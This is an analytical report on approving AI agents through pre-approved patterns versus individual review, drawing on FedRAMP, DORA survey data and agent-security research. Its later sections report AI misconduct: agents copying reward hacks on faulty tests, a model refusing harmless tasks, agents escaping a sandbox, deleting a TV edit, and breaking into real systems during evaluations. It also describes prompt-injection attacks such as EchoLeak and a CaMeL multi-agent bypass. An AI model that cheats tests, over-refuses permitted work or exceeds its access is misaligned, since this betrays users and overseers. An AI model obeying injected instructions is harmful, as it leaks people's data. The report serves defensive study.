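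The number of authorisations also rose sharply. GSA (2025) announced 114 by July of the 2025 fiscal year, more than double the total for the whole previous year, and the year ended with a record 144. Little of the increase came from FedRAMP 20x, since the pilot can account for at most 12 of the 144. The other 132 or more came through the older process.

Much of the increase probably came from clearing a backlog. FedRAMP (2025) counted 118 authorised products by the end of July but only 69 new packages submitted under the older process, so many of the products must have been waiting since earlier years. Submissions rose more modestly. If the rate of 69 in ten months continued, the year's total would be about 24% above the previous record. A company that introduces a pattern while clearing its old queue may likewise see approvals double in the first year, even if the number of teams that want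 an agent has barely changed.

The pilots are more informative about what makes a check quick. In the first, FedRAMP let providers present their evidence however they liked, and the results ranged from excellent to "terribly confusing", according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. In the second, reviewers worked significantly faster when submissions were machine-readable, used a consistent format and clearly defined what would count as a failure. For the support agent, that would mean sending the checker the agent's configuration in a fixed format, with a rule such as "fail if any tool can send messages". The checker could read this faster than a page of prose about the agent's security, and it would be stronger evidence.

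Old approvals were less reusable than one might expect. None of the providers in the first pilot wanted to reuse an existing assessment such as SOC 2, a common private audit of a company's security controls. One likely reason is that an audit written for one purpose seldom covers what another reviewer needs to know. Assessors in the second pilot said they were unsure how deeply they had to test, so two services with the same authorisation could receive quite different scrutiny.

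FedRAMP 20x has since moved from a pilot to a regular path. According to *FedRAMP 20x*, a guide from the compliance software vendor Secureframe, authorisations are now called certifications, and services with the old "FedRAMP Ready" label had until November 17, 2026 to convert to the new Class A. FedRAMP's director, Pete Waterman, said the new process proves that "security and speed can coexist". The published times and counts support only the claim about speed. To test the claim about security, FedRAMP would have to compare the serious flaws later found in similar services approved under each process.

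### What software teams report about their platforms

An internal developer platform is a company's shared set of tools for building and running software, and it usually includes paved roads. DORA (2024) compared survey respondents who used one with those who didn't. The following year, DORA's *State of AI-Assisted Software Development* (2025) asked how good the platforms were:

| Outcome | 2024: users compared with non-users | 2025: better platforms compared with worse ones |
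|---|---|---|
| Individual productivity | 8% higher | Higher |
| Team performance | 10% higher | Higher |
| Organisational performance | 6% higher | Higher |
| Throughput of changes | 8% lower | Slightly higher |
| Stability of changes | 14% lower | Slightly lower |

The percentages come from survey answers, so the last row means that platform users reported more failures and more rework, not that 14 more changes in every 100 failed.

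The lower throughput contradicts the expectation that a paved road speeds things up. DORA suggests that each change has to pass through more automated systems for testing, security and deployment, and that every handoff takes a little time. Respondents who had to use the platform for everything reported 6% lower throughput, which fits the idea that a paved road slows people down when it doesn't suit their work. Productivity was 5% higher where developers could complete their tasks without help from another team. A pre-approved pattern could easily miss this benefit if teams had to file a ticket and wait for someone to check that their deployment matched the pattern.

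The 2024 finding of lower throughput compares having a platform with having none, while the 2025 finding of higher throughput compares good platforms with bad ones, so the change doesn't show that platforms got faster. By 2025, 90% of respondents' organisations had at least one platform, which left few without one for the original comparison. The productivity gains also seem to take time to settle. In the 2024 data they appeared early, shrank, and then recovered as the platform matured, so a company that judged its new patterns after six months might get a misleading result.

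Lower stability appeared in both years. DORA thinks this may be a form of risk compensation, in which teams experiment more and accept more small failures because the platform makes mistakes quick and easy to reverse. That is reasonable for a website, where engineers can restore the previous version in minutes, but much less so for an agent that emails a customer's medical details to a stranger, which nobody can undo. A company should therefore be more willing to pre-approve agents whose mistakes it can reverse.

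DORA also asked about AI directly, though mostly about developers using it to write software. AI adoption had a strong positive association with organisational performance where platforms were good and a negligible one where they were poor. Heavy AI users also reported more friction on good platforms, perhaps partly because those platforms blocked things the company didn't allow, as intended.

There do not seem to be any newer survey results than these. InfoQ's *New DORA Report Claims Strong Engineering Foundations Drive AI Return on Investment* (2026) covers a DORA framework for calculating the financial return on AI, which builds on the 2025 report. *AI is an Amplifier* (Harvey, 2026), a talk by DORA's lead, also presents the 2025 research.

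### Why troubled teams could make platforms look bad

DORA's third explanation for the lower stability in 2024 is that teams with many failures may build platforms to fix them. Suppose that without a platform, 100 troubled teams would see 20% of their changes fail, and 100 steady teams would see 10% fail. The troubled teams are more eager for a fix, so 80 of them adopt a platform, compared with 40 of the steady teams. Suppose also that the platform prevents a tenth of the failures on every team that uses it.

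The teams with a platform would then have an average failure rate of 15%, and the teams without one would have 12.5%. A survey would show a failure rate one-fifth higher among platform users, although the platform had helped every team that adopted it.

The bias can also make platforms look more useful than they are, because rich, well-organised companies may have both better platforms and better engineers. The same people also rate both the platform and their team's performance. DORA noticed in 2025 that developers' general impression of a platform strongly influenced how they rated each of its features. Developers who like the platform may well rate their team's performance more generously too.

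DORA responded to problems like these in its 2025 report by mostly describing comparisons instead of effects, explaining that "we don't want to give false assurances" about what causes what. Its results are good evidence that platforms tend to go with higher reported productivity and lower reported stability, but weak evidence about what would happen to a company that built one.

A company could get better evidence by running a trial with its own teams. If 40 teams want to use a new agent pattern, the company could choose 20 at random to start now and keep the other 20 under individual review for six months. The two groups would differ only by chance at the start, so a large difference in waiting times would almost certainly be due to the pattern. Forty teams would be far too few to detect a difference in rare, serious failures.

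### BCG's lanes and the "small capability"

Advice on AI agents draws heavily on these software practices. For example, BCG estimates that under its review lanes, at least 75% of requests would go through self-service and only 5% to 15% would need a full review.

A rough calculation shows that total staff time depends heavily on how many requests need full review. Suppose each request takes a quarter of a day through self-service, two days with a quick check, or ten days with a full review. If 100 requests split 75, 20 and 5, they take about 109 days in all. If they split 75, 10 and 15, they take about 189 days. Both totals are far below the 1,000 days needed to review every request in full. BCG expects the share needing full review to be higher at first and to fall as a company learns which safeguards work. A manager under pressure could also lower that share by sending difficult cases through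 a quicker process.

BCG's example for the self-service lane is an assistant that summarises internal meetings and drafts follow-up emails for the organiser to send. Its example for full review is an assistant that drafts credit memos for small-business loans. Both only write drafts, but a bad credit memo could lead a lender to turn down a borrower, so the different treatment makes sense. The middle-lane example is more troubling, because the company extends a customer-service chatbot to a new product line and also adds "a small capability" that drafts call summaries for its staff.

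Combining approved parts can cause problems here. Suppose the company saves the call summaries in customers' records, which the chatbot already reads when it answers questions. A caller says that a manager has promised a full refund, and the summary records the claim. The next day the customer asks the chatbot about a refund, and the chatbot finds the promise in the record and confirms it. The chatbot and the summaries each work as designed, but together they lead the company to confirm a refund on the customer's word alone.

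The person who does the quick review might catch this. But a team could answer BCG's routing questions honestly without mentioning that the chatbot will read the summaries. The form would be better if teams also had to state what the new capability can read, where its output goes, and which other systems use that output. If any answer involves another agent, the request should probably leave the quick review.

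The single inventory in BCG's proposal would help. It would record every use of AI, including those in the self-service lane, so that the company can find affected systems if a new weakness appears. If the inventory also listed connections, software could search it for pairs like the chatbot and the call summaries.

### Why people go around the process

BCG warns that slow review drives teams to use AI without telling anyone. It gives no figures, but the interviews in DORA's 2025 report make the warning easy to believe. One participant described the uncertainty of planning a project when every new firewall rule might require "a two- or three-week process". A team that expects ten such delays may well look for a way to avoid them.

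Hidden use can also occur under pre-approval. DORA describes an "ivory tower" platform, where a central team imposes rigid tools without asking developers what they need, and developers resort to unofficial workarounds. A company that wrote twenty agent patterns without talking to its support staff could end up with as much hidden use as one with a slow committee. In either case, its official record would look excellent because it would omit the risky agents.

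To find out which problem it has, a company would need to look for agents that were never submitted for review. It could compare its inventory with the accounts that agents use to reach company data, and ask the owners of any unlisted agents why they skipped the process. Faster review would help if most owners were waiting for a decision, but if most had an approved pattern available and found it unusable, writing more patterns of the same kind would not help.

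DORA also found that the benefits of AI were larger in organisations with a clear, well-communicated position on AI, including which tools people may use. This is another comparison between organisations, so it doesn't prove that the clear position caused the larger benefits, but publishing a list of permitted agents takes little effort.

### How closely reviewers look

Case-by-case review finds problems only if reviewers pay attention, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking* quotes a review of how firms manage major technology changes. Change advisory boards approved over 90% of the major changes they examined, and at some firms the board rejected none in 2019. The review questioned whether such boards provide much assurance.

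A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether a review board is effective. A board that reviews 200 changes in a year and rejects 20 has a 90% approval rate. If 20 of those changes had serious faults, the board could have caught all of them, or only about two if it chose at random. Even a board that never rejects anything might do some good, if teams fix their mistakes because they know someone will look. But a board that approved everything for a year should have to show that this happened.

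Approving an agent's actions one at a time is the same kind of review on a much smaller scale, and it leaves even less time for thought. An employee who clears 400 of the support agent's drafts in an eight-hour day has at most 72 seconds for each, even without breaks or other work. If nearly all the drafts are fine, the employee also gets very little practice at spotting a bad one. A company could quadruple the time per draft by requiring approval only for the 100 that quote from a customer's record, but it would then have to trust the software that selects them.

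A company can measure its reviewers' attention directly by planting mistakes. The employee sees about 2,000 drafts in a five-day week. Suppose the security team adds 20 that reveal something they shouldn't, with a block that stops them from reaching a real customer, and the employee catches 5. The true detection rate is then probably between 9% and 49%. That range is wide, but even at the top of it the employee would miss more than half of such drafts. The company would do better to limit which records the agent can read than to rely on the pattern's condition that "an employee reads every draft."

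## Experiments on agents built from approved patterns

Researchers have tried to limit what an agent can do, so that its safety doesn't depend on an employee noticing a bad draft. If such a limit holds wherever the agent works, one approval can cover many deployments. The experiments suggest that limits built into an agent's software carry over to new deployments better than test scores do, but the limits can fail when agents pass work to each other.

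### Six ways to restrict an agent

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that share the principle that once an agent has read text from an untrusted source, that text must have no way to trigger a harmful action.

- An action selector picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees what they return.
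- Under plan-then-execute, the agent fixes its list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted.
- Map-reduce gives each untrusted document to a separate model that can do no harm and may return only something simple, such as yes or no, for a later step to combine.
- The dual LLM pattern lets one model plan and use tools without seeing untrusted text, while a second model reads that text but has no tools.
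- Under code-then-execute, the agent writes a program for the whole task, and the program then runs on the untrusted data.
- Context minimisation deletes the user's request once the agent has acted on it, so that instructions hidden in the request can't affect the reply.

Unlike a deployment pattern, these designs don't cover the data, the staff or the setting. But a company could require one of them as part of a deployment pattern, and a checker could confirm from the agent's code that the agent follows it.

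Each design leaves some harm possible. Suppose a user asks an assistant to email today's schedule to a manager, and somebody has planted an instruction in the calendar. Under plan-then-execute, the instruction can't add a new recipient, but it can rewrite the message. A stranger's email could not make the support agent open another customer's record, but it could influence the wording of the draft.

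Beurer-Kellner and colleagues work through how the designs would apply to ten example agents, including a customer-service chatbot and a résumé screener, but they don't measure the results. They think general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees. This favours patterns for narrow tasks, such as drafting replies, over a pattern for "office assistants".

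### How CaMeL works

Google DeepMind's CaMeL (Capabilities for Machine Learning) is a working version of code-then-execute. Suppose an employee asks an agent to email the complaints manager a summary of a customer's latest complaint.

1. A planning model reads the employee's request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the complaint, and writes a short program.
2. Ordinary software, called an interpreter, runs the program. It fetches the complaint and stores it under a name, so the planning model can refer to the text without seeing it.
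3. The program passes the complaint to a second model, which writes the summary but has no tools.
4. The interpreter keeps track of where each piece of data came from and who may see it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks this information against the company's policy. It could, for example, refuse to email private data to an outside address.

If the complaint contains an instruction to send the customer list to a stranger, the program won't send it, because it has no step for doing so. The second model might still write a misleading summary.

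CaMeL seems well suited to advance approval because its main guarantee comes from the interpreter and doesn't depend on how well a particular model resists manipulation. If a company replaced the planning model, the new one still wouldn't see the complaint.

But CaMeL makes agents less useful. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (Tallam and Miller, 2025) gives an early figure of 67% of tasks completed on AgentDojo, a standard set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), however, describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an unprotected agent. Newer results show that the difference in performance depends heavily on the model.

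Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, adapted AgentDojo so that a lead agent hands parts of each task to specialist agents. They ran 97 harmless tasks and 949 attacks on each model, with and without CaMeL on every agent:

| Model | Tasks completed, unprotected | Tasks completed, CaMeL | Attacks that succeeded, unprotected | Attacks that succeeded, CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
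| Claude Fable 5 | 91% | 84% | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 87% | 73% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78% | 38% | 36.1% | 0.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76% | 42% | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 28% | 13% | 2.1% | 0% |

Claude Fable 5 refused some harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the setting with attacks. Its task figures leave these out, and including them lowers its completion rate from 69% to 54%.

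With GPT-4.1, CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks but halved the number of completed tasks. The newest models lost far fewer tasks. On a second set of tasks, which involved maintaining industrial equipment, the completion rate fell from 88% to 82% for GPT-5.5 and from 88% to 67% for Claude Fable 5, so the loss also depends on the type of task. A company would have to measure the loss on its own tasks to know whether a CaMeL pattern was worth using.

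Most of the lost tasks failed because the planning model has to write the whole program before seeing any data. If a complaint mentions an earlier order, an ordinary agent can look the order up, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if its program already allows for it. More worryingly, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that a specialist agent that couldn't find data for the requested dates sometimes returned data for nearby dates, and the lead agent's program continued regardless. Restricting an agent to make it harder to hijack can therefore also hide its ordinary mistakes.

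A pattern based on CaMeL would also take work to maintain. Tallam and Miller point out that every tool needs its own policy, which can lead to inconsistent rules in a company with hundreds of tools. CaMeL also treats the user's request as trusted, so it offers little protection if an employee pastes text containing hidden instructions into the request.

### What a clean test result is worth

In the table, CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's task success by about 13 percentage points and stopped no attacks, since none had succeeded without it. The newest models may still need the protection, because these were fixed attacks from a known benchmark, and other 2026 tests suggest that new attacks work better.

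*AutoDojo* (2026) generates fresh attacks instead of reusing a fixed list. In its tests on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a filter called PIGuard cut the success rate of the fixed attacks to zero, but the fresh ones still succeeded 8.2% of the time. The filter also lowered task completion from 89.5% to 54.4%.

*The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports the same contrast. No attack succeeded on the selected older cases, whatever the defence. On newly generated cases, attacks succeeded 17.5% of the time without a defence and 2.5% with CaMeL, which completed only 27.5% of the tasks. PromptArmor, a lighter defence, let through 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. If the test had 40 cases, which would fit all these rates, one attack succeeded against CaMeL and three against PromptArmor. That difference is too small to show that CaMeL is safer in practice, although its design still gives a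 better reason to trust it against untried attacks.

A clean result on a standard benchmark is therefore weak evidence for approving a pattern. It is equally weak evidence for a case-by-case reviewer, who may well rely on the same benchmark.

An agent's vulnerability to attack also depends on how much the user leaves it to decide. In *AutoDojo*'s banking tests on an unprotected Gemini 2.5 Flash, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the choice of action open and 13.9% when the user fully specified the task. A deployment pattern can fix the task in advance. "Draft a reply to this message" should be safer than "deal with my inbox", even if the agent has the same tools.

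### Using the same design in a new setting

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tried CaMeL on agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. The planning model can't see the screen, so it has to write a plan with branches for whatever might appear, such as a login page or a cookie banner. These plans had about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with about 5 and 4 on AgentDojo.

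The main guarantee still held, because text on a web page couldn't add a step to the plan. But the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading unprotected ones.

In the new setting, attackers could also disguise an advertisement as a cookie banner. The agent would then follow its own approved plan for closing such banners and click on the advertisement. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. CaMeL's policies would be hard to apply here because a click might close a banner or delete a file, whereas a tool for sending email has a clear meaning. A company that had approved CaMeL for its email agents would therefore need a new review before using it for agents that click, even though the design is the same.

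### Protected agents that were unsafe together

Peters-Gill and colleagues also tested whether CaMeL still protects agents when they work together. They built a system with three agents, each protected by CaMeL. A lead agent asked a database agent for information about job applicants, summarised it, and told a notification agent to send the summary to a colleague. The database contained a planted instruction to email the applicants' data to an outside address.

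The database agent and the lead agent treated the planted text as untrusted data and kept to their plans. But the lead agent put its summary into its request to the notification agent. Because CaMeL treats requests as trusted input, the notification agent's planning model took the planted instruction as part of the request and emailed the data to the outsider.

This is a combination failure demonstrated on real models. A match check of each agent would have missed it, because all three agents met the condition "runs CaMeL". Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that any group of CaMeL agents with an untrusted source has this weakness if users can ask for tasks that pass on what one agent has read. The restricted queue from the theory section largely avoids the problem because it carries only a ticket number and a choice of five messages, so a planted instruction cannot fit in it.

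In the larger test, about 9 of 4,745 attacks got past CaMeL on the individual agents, and all of them exploited this gap. That rate may understate the risk, since an attacker who understood the gap could target it.

The proposed repair sends trusted instructions and untrusted data between agents separately, and the interpreter does not mix them. No attack succeeded against the repaired system, but task completion for GPT-5.5 fell further, from 73% to 66%. The repair covers only agents arranged in a hierarchy, where each agent takes instructions from one other agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues leave message queues and shared memory to future work, so the ticket queue between the Pattern A and Pattern B agents would still need its own analysis.

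### One changed rule

A deployment pattern also includes rules about how agents share work and what happens when they fail. *Institutional Red-Teaming* (Chen, 2026) tested how much one such rule matters by changing only that rule.

Three copies of a model play a game of up to three rounds. Each copy holds some resources and decides how much to contribute to a shared target. If they miss the target, a rule decides which agent is eliminated, which stands for a penalty such as having its computing time cut or being shut down. Chen ran five rules on seven models across 228 combinations of resources and targets, for 33,924 games in all. The table gives the average share of agents eliminated for three of the models:

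| Who is eliminated after a failed round | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody until the end, then everyone | 41% | 23% | 0% |
| One agent at random | 16% | 40% | 21% |
| One agent by vote | 18% | 76% | 47% |
| The agent with the least | 48% | 71% | 46% |
| The agent with the most | 9% | 37% | 58% |

Changing only the rule moved the average by 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. The safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro was the most dangerous one for Claude Haiku 4.5, so a company that tested a pattern on Gemini and then switched to Claude could go from the best rule to the worst while using the same pattern.

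The wording of a rule also had a large effect. In one-round games with GPT-5.1, the poorest agent was eliminated 81% of the time when the agents were told that the poorest would lose, and 22% of the time when the rule worked the same way but they weren't told. Over three rounds, the rate among agents who weren't told rose to 65% as they worked out who was losing.

Chen concludes that a new deployment can reuse the testing procedure but can't rely on the benchmark's numbers. A company should rerun the test in its own setting, and again after any change to the model, the prompt, the resources or the rule. Much of this could be automated, even though it resembles case-by-case review. Four games under each of the five rules, about as many as Chen ran for each combination, would total only 20. The results would be rough, but they could reveal differences as large as those in the table. Including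 these tests would make the match check slower but much more informative.

The game is very simple, though. The agents couldn't talk to each other, and the standard instructions told them to survive and become the richest, goals few companies would give their support agents. With a cooperative goal, GPT-5.1 still eliminated the poorest agent 68% of the time, down from 87%. The results are good evidence that a rule can interact with a model in unexpected ways, but they offer little help in deciding which rule a company should choose.

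### Certificates of readiness

Two 2026 papers propose certifying agents with a score. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes running an agent through simulated cases based on the regulations for its industry. An agent that passed at least 95% of the cases could launch, one that passed 80% to 95% would need a person's approval, and the system would block the rest.

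Simulated trials can reveal local facts that a general pattern misses. In one trial at a Vietnamese bank, a screening agent missed two matches with people on a UN sanctions list because a rule dropped the accent marks from Vietnamese names.

Tuan and Sanyal's main experiment compared ways of writing test cases. It did not measure whether certified agents caused less harm. They generated 5,400 cases, 1,800 with each of three language models. In the main set of 1,800, their method covered 48% of 125 regulatory requirements, compared with 33% for a method based on imaginary users and 41% for simply asking a model to write tests. The difference between their method and simply asking could be due to chance. When run, the cases written with their method detected only 40% of deliberately planted faults. The proposed certificate would require tests that cover 95% of the requirements, about twice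 what their method achieved.

No agent in the pilot reached the 95% pass mark, and Tuan and Sanyal call their thresholds illustrative. The pilot's test suites had 30 cases each, so an agent with a true failure rate of 10% would still reach 95% about 18% of the time. A pass rate also counts every case equally, so an agent could miss a sanctioned person and still pass by answering routine questions well.

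*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) scores an agent from 0 to 100 on behaviour, context, compliance and governance, and combines the scores so that one weak area pulls the total down sharply. An agent needs 65 to be "ready with caveats" and 85 to be "ready". Some faults, such as a prohibited use, keep the total below 65 however good the rest is.

Bousetouane tested 12 configurations, which combined three models, two industries, and either a weak or a well-prepared setup. Each configuration got its score from 25 test turns and was then given an exam of 10 different turns. The score almost perfectly separated the four that passed the exam from the eight that failed. Across the 32 possible pairs of one that passed and one that failed, the failing configuration scored lower in 31 and tied in one. This gives the reported accuracy measure (AUC) of 0.98, where 0.5 would be guessing.

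The ranking is impressive, but a company has to decide which ratings are good enough for deployment. Two of the three configurations rated "ready with caveats" failed the exam. All three rated "ready" passed, but there would be a one in eight chance of that even if half of all such agents failed.

A larger set of 10,000 turns gives more useful evidence about what a company should approve. The strongest model failed 49% of the adversarial tests with the weak setup, while a mid-sized model failed only 0.5% with the good one. A company that looked only at the model would have missed most of this difference. Approving the setup alone would also be a mistake, because the weakest model still failed 52% of the tests with the good setup. The good setup combined better instructions, tools and safeguards, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered.

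Both papers have commercial connections. Tuan founded the company whose platform the first paper evaluates, and Bousetouane works for ProofAgent.ai, which develops the scoring system used in the second. Neither certificate would show whether approved agents are safe when used together. Tuan and Sanyal's covers one version of one agent, and they leave groups of agents to later work. Bousetouane scored agents one at a time.

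### Cheating that spreads between agents

An agent's behaviour can also change when it sees what other agents have done. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one of the tests was wrong, so correct code would always fail it. The instructions told the agents not to write code just to satisfy particular tests, and to report a task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent cheated if it wrote code just to pass the faulty test.

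Vaid ran 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them using the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, the agents could read a record of their teammates' work, where the system had marked code that passed the tests as accepted. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The model and its rules were the same in both settings, so a test of one agent alone would have missed most of the risk. This problem affects case-by-case review as much as pre-approval. One agent's mistake can also spread to others that would probably have behaved well, unlike in the earlier example, where a flawed pattern was copied 200 times.

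Suppose several support agents can read each other's approved replies. One invents a delivery date, and an employee with hundreds of drafts to clear approves it. The other agents may start inventing dates too, because the approved reply makes this look acceptable. Vaid tested only programming, so nobody knows how often this would happen with customer mail.

The risk differs greatly between models. Only 9% of GPT-4.1 agents cheated without an accepted cheat in the record, but 86% did with one. For GPT-5.6 Terra, the share rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. A pattern that lets teams choose from a list of approved models should therefore require this experiment for each model.

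The test would take only a few runs. An agent that cheats 7% of the time alone would get through five solo tests without cheating about 70% of the time. With an accepted cheat in view, five tests would catch the agent cheating at least once about 99% of the time, even at the 58% rate. It is hard to know to look for the problem, but once someone has found it, a company can add the test to every match check.

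Catching the first cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record copied it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed an earlier acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. Warnings from an honest teammate worked much better if they came before the system accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the record marked it as accepted.

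A company that suspends an agent after a failure should probably also remove its bad work from any record that other agents read. Vaid did not test removal, but some results suggest that a fresh start helps. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first one's notes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a difference small enough to be chance.

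Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so they provide little evidence of how often cheating begins in real use. But they are strong evidence that agents that behave safely on their own may not do so in a group.

### The trial that would settle it

None of these experiments compares pattern approval with individual review on the same deployments, the comparison a company or regulator most needs. A trial could do this by having a separate team hide flaws in some test deployments. Some flaws would be local, such as private details in the free-text notes of account records. Others would involve a connection to another agent or a change made after approval. Neither the pattern writers nor the reviewers would know which deployments had flaws.

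Different people would carry out a match check and a full review of every deployment. The organisers would count the flaws each method missed, the sound deployments each rejected, and the staff time each took. If full review caught 70% of the flaws and pattern approval 55%, about 165 flawed deployments would be enough to detect the difference. This is far fewer than the 3,800 real deployments per method in the earlier calculation, because the organisers would know where the flaws were. The trial would need a similar number of sound deployments to count wrongful rejections.

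The trial would also need several patterns, written by different teams. If all 330 deployments used one pattern, a single oversight in it could decide the result. With ten patterns and the illustrative figures used earlier, the trial would take about 3,000 staff days to write the patterns, 3,300 for full reviews and 330 for match checks. That is about 30 person-years, which is too much for most companies but feasible for a regulator or a group of large firms.

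Combination failures need a separate experiment because they arise only when people connect agents over time. The organisers could set up 20 test offices with the same work and randomly assign ten to pattern approval and ten to individual review. Staff would add, change and connect agents for three months, and an outside team would then look for harmful combinations. If the team found serious ones in eight offices under one method and only two under the other, the difference would probably not be due to chance, though a difference of seven to three easily could be.

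Both experiments should also include a mixed method, in which most agents get only a match check and reviewers use the time saved to examine connections between agents. This method might catch more problems than either of the others. Test offices can't show whether faster approval leads companies to use more agents, so finding that out would still require a field trial with real teams, like the 40-team trial described earlier.

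## Incidents with agents assembled from approved components

Companies have also learned about combination failures from agents in actual use. The most informative cases are those in which someone had permitted each part and the connection between the parts did the damage. Five well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 fit, though only one was a theft:

| Case and date of disclosure | Kind | What people had permitted | Unplanned link | Outcome |
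|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salesloft Drift, August 2025 | Real loss | A chatbot's access to companies' customer records | An intruder at the chatbot's supplier got the access keys | Thieves copied data from many companies |
| EchoLeak, June 2025 | Demonstration | An office assistant that reads a user's mail and files | An outsider's email could make the assistant send data out | No known theft |
| GitHub connector, May 2025 | Demonstration | An agent's access to a developer's public and private projects | Strangers' text in a public project could reach private ones | Researchers extracted data from a demonstration account |
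| ServiceNow agents, November 2025 | Demonstration | Several agents with different powers | Default settings let weak agents call on powerful ones | A test user saw a restricted ticket |
| Anthropic's evaluations, July and September 2026 | Test incident | Hacking exercises in a sealed environment | The environment had internet access | Models broke into real organisations' systems |

Some better-known accidents fall outside this section. In Bot Mutiny's *WorkOS Says AI Agent Escaped Researcher's Sandbox and Pulled Customer Records* (2026), the victim is a software company that had never approved the agent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent with access to a production server, and that one dangerous permission is enough to explain the accident. TechRadar's *AI agent reportedly wipes entire season of Swedish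 TV show before premiere* puts the loss at "hundreds of days" of work.

### A chatbot that had passed a security review

Drift is an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors. It usually connects to Salesforce, which many companies use to store customer records, through an access token, a digital key that lets one program into another. *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that thieves used stolen Drift tokens to copy large volumes of data from many companies between August 8 and at least August 18, 2025. The thieves then searched the data for passwords and keys to other systems. By September, 22 companies had confirmed that the breach affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025).

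Customers had authorised the connection, and Salesforce had almost certainly reviewed the app individually, because Drift was on AppExchange, Salesforce's app marketplace. According to Salesforce's *How the AppExchange Security Review Works*, a supplier can't list an app that fails the security review. *The Top 20 Vulnerabilities Found in the AppExchange Security Review* (Teppo, 2023), a post on Salesforce's own blog, says the process is known to be one of the most rigorous of any app marketplace. Salesforce also warns suppliers that the review is a "black-box, time-limited process" that sometimes misses whole types of problem at first.

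According to The Record, investigators found that an intruder had access to a GitHub account belonging to Salesloft, Drift's owner, from March to June 2025. The intruder then got into Drift's cloud systems and stole the tokens, so the theft did not depend on anything the chatbot said or did. Salesloft had bought Drift in 2024, so a customer that approved the chatbot before the sale had assessed a different company's security.

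A review at launch could not have found an intruder who arrived years later, but it could have reduced the loss by giving Drift access to fewer records or making the tokens expire sooner. A pattern could have set the same limits for every chatbot of this kind. A reviewer would also have needed to know what the records contained. The stolen data included support cases, where people may type passwords into free text, as the support agent's colleagues typed customers' illnesses into account notes.

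Salesforce and Salesloft were in the best position to notice the theft while it was happening because they could see many customers at once. One company exporting a lot of records through Drift might have looked ordinary, but dozens doing so in the same week would have been suspicious. On August 20, 12 days after the first known theft, the two companies revoked all of Drift's tokens, and Salesforce removed the app from its marketplace.

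The first warnings understated the problem. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Salesloft asked customers on August 20 to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but didn't mention the stolen tokens. Salesloft also indicated at first that customers who didn't use Salesforce were safe. By August 28, Larsen and colleagues had found that a thief had used other Drift tokens to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts, and they advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift as compromised. A customer with an up-to-date list of its connections could have cancelled all of them on the first day.

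The case also shows how individually sound decisions can add up to a large risk. Suppose a company connects 50 outside apps to its customer records, and each has a 1% chance per year of a breach like Drift's. A reviewer could reasonably accept each app. But if the breaches are independent, the company has about a 39% chance of at least one each year, a risk that only someone reviewing all 50 together would see.

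### Screenshots from 343 companies

A second production case, from September 2026, is less clear. *AI agents leak 13K screenshots from 343 tech firms* (Corvin, 2026) reports that AI coding agents had put more than 13,000 screenshots into public code repositories, exposing customer records and unreleased features. *AI models are sharing sensitive data from tech companies* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covers the same exposure under the name PixelLeak. Anyone could have opened the images, but that is a lesser harm than a known theft.

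Whether PixelLeak was a combination failure depends on what each firm had approved. A firm might well have let an agent take screenshots to check its work, and separately let it upload files to a code repository, without considering that the screenshots could become public. A reviewer of that deployment could have found the problem by asking where the screenshots go.

The same mistake at 343 firms probably came more from how coding agents usually work than from carelessness at each firm. That favours a pre-approved pattern, because one condition, such as "images go only to private storage", could have protected every team that used it. But whoever wrote the pattern would have had to think of that condition, and if they hadn't, a few individual reviewers might still have asked the right question.

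### EchoLeak and the limits of a customer's review

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can search a user's email and files to answer questions. In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Labs found that an outsider could make Copilot leak internal data by sending an employee an email. The employee didn't have to click anything, only ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes how the researchers got past Microsoft's three relevant defences: a filter for suspicious instructions, a filter for outside links, and a list of approved addresses from which Copilot's window could load images.

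The approved image list included a Microsoft Teams address, which seems a safe choice for a Microsoft product. The service at that address would fetch content from other websites on request. The list and the service each worked as their designers intended, but together they allowed contact with almost any website.

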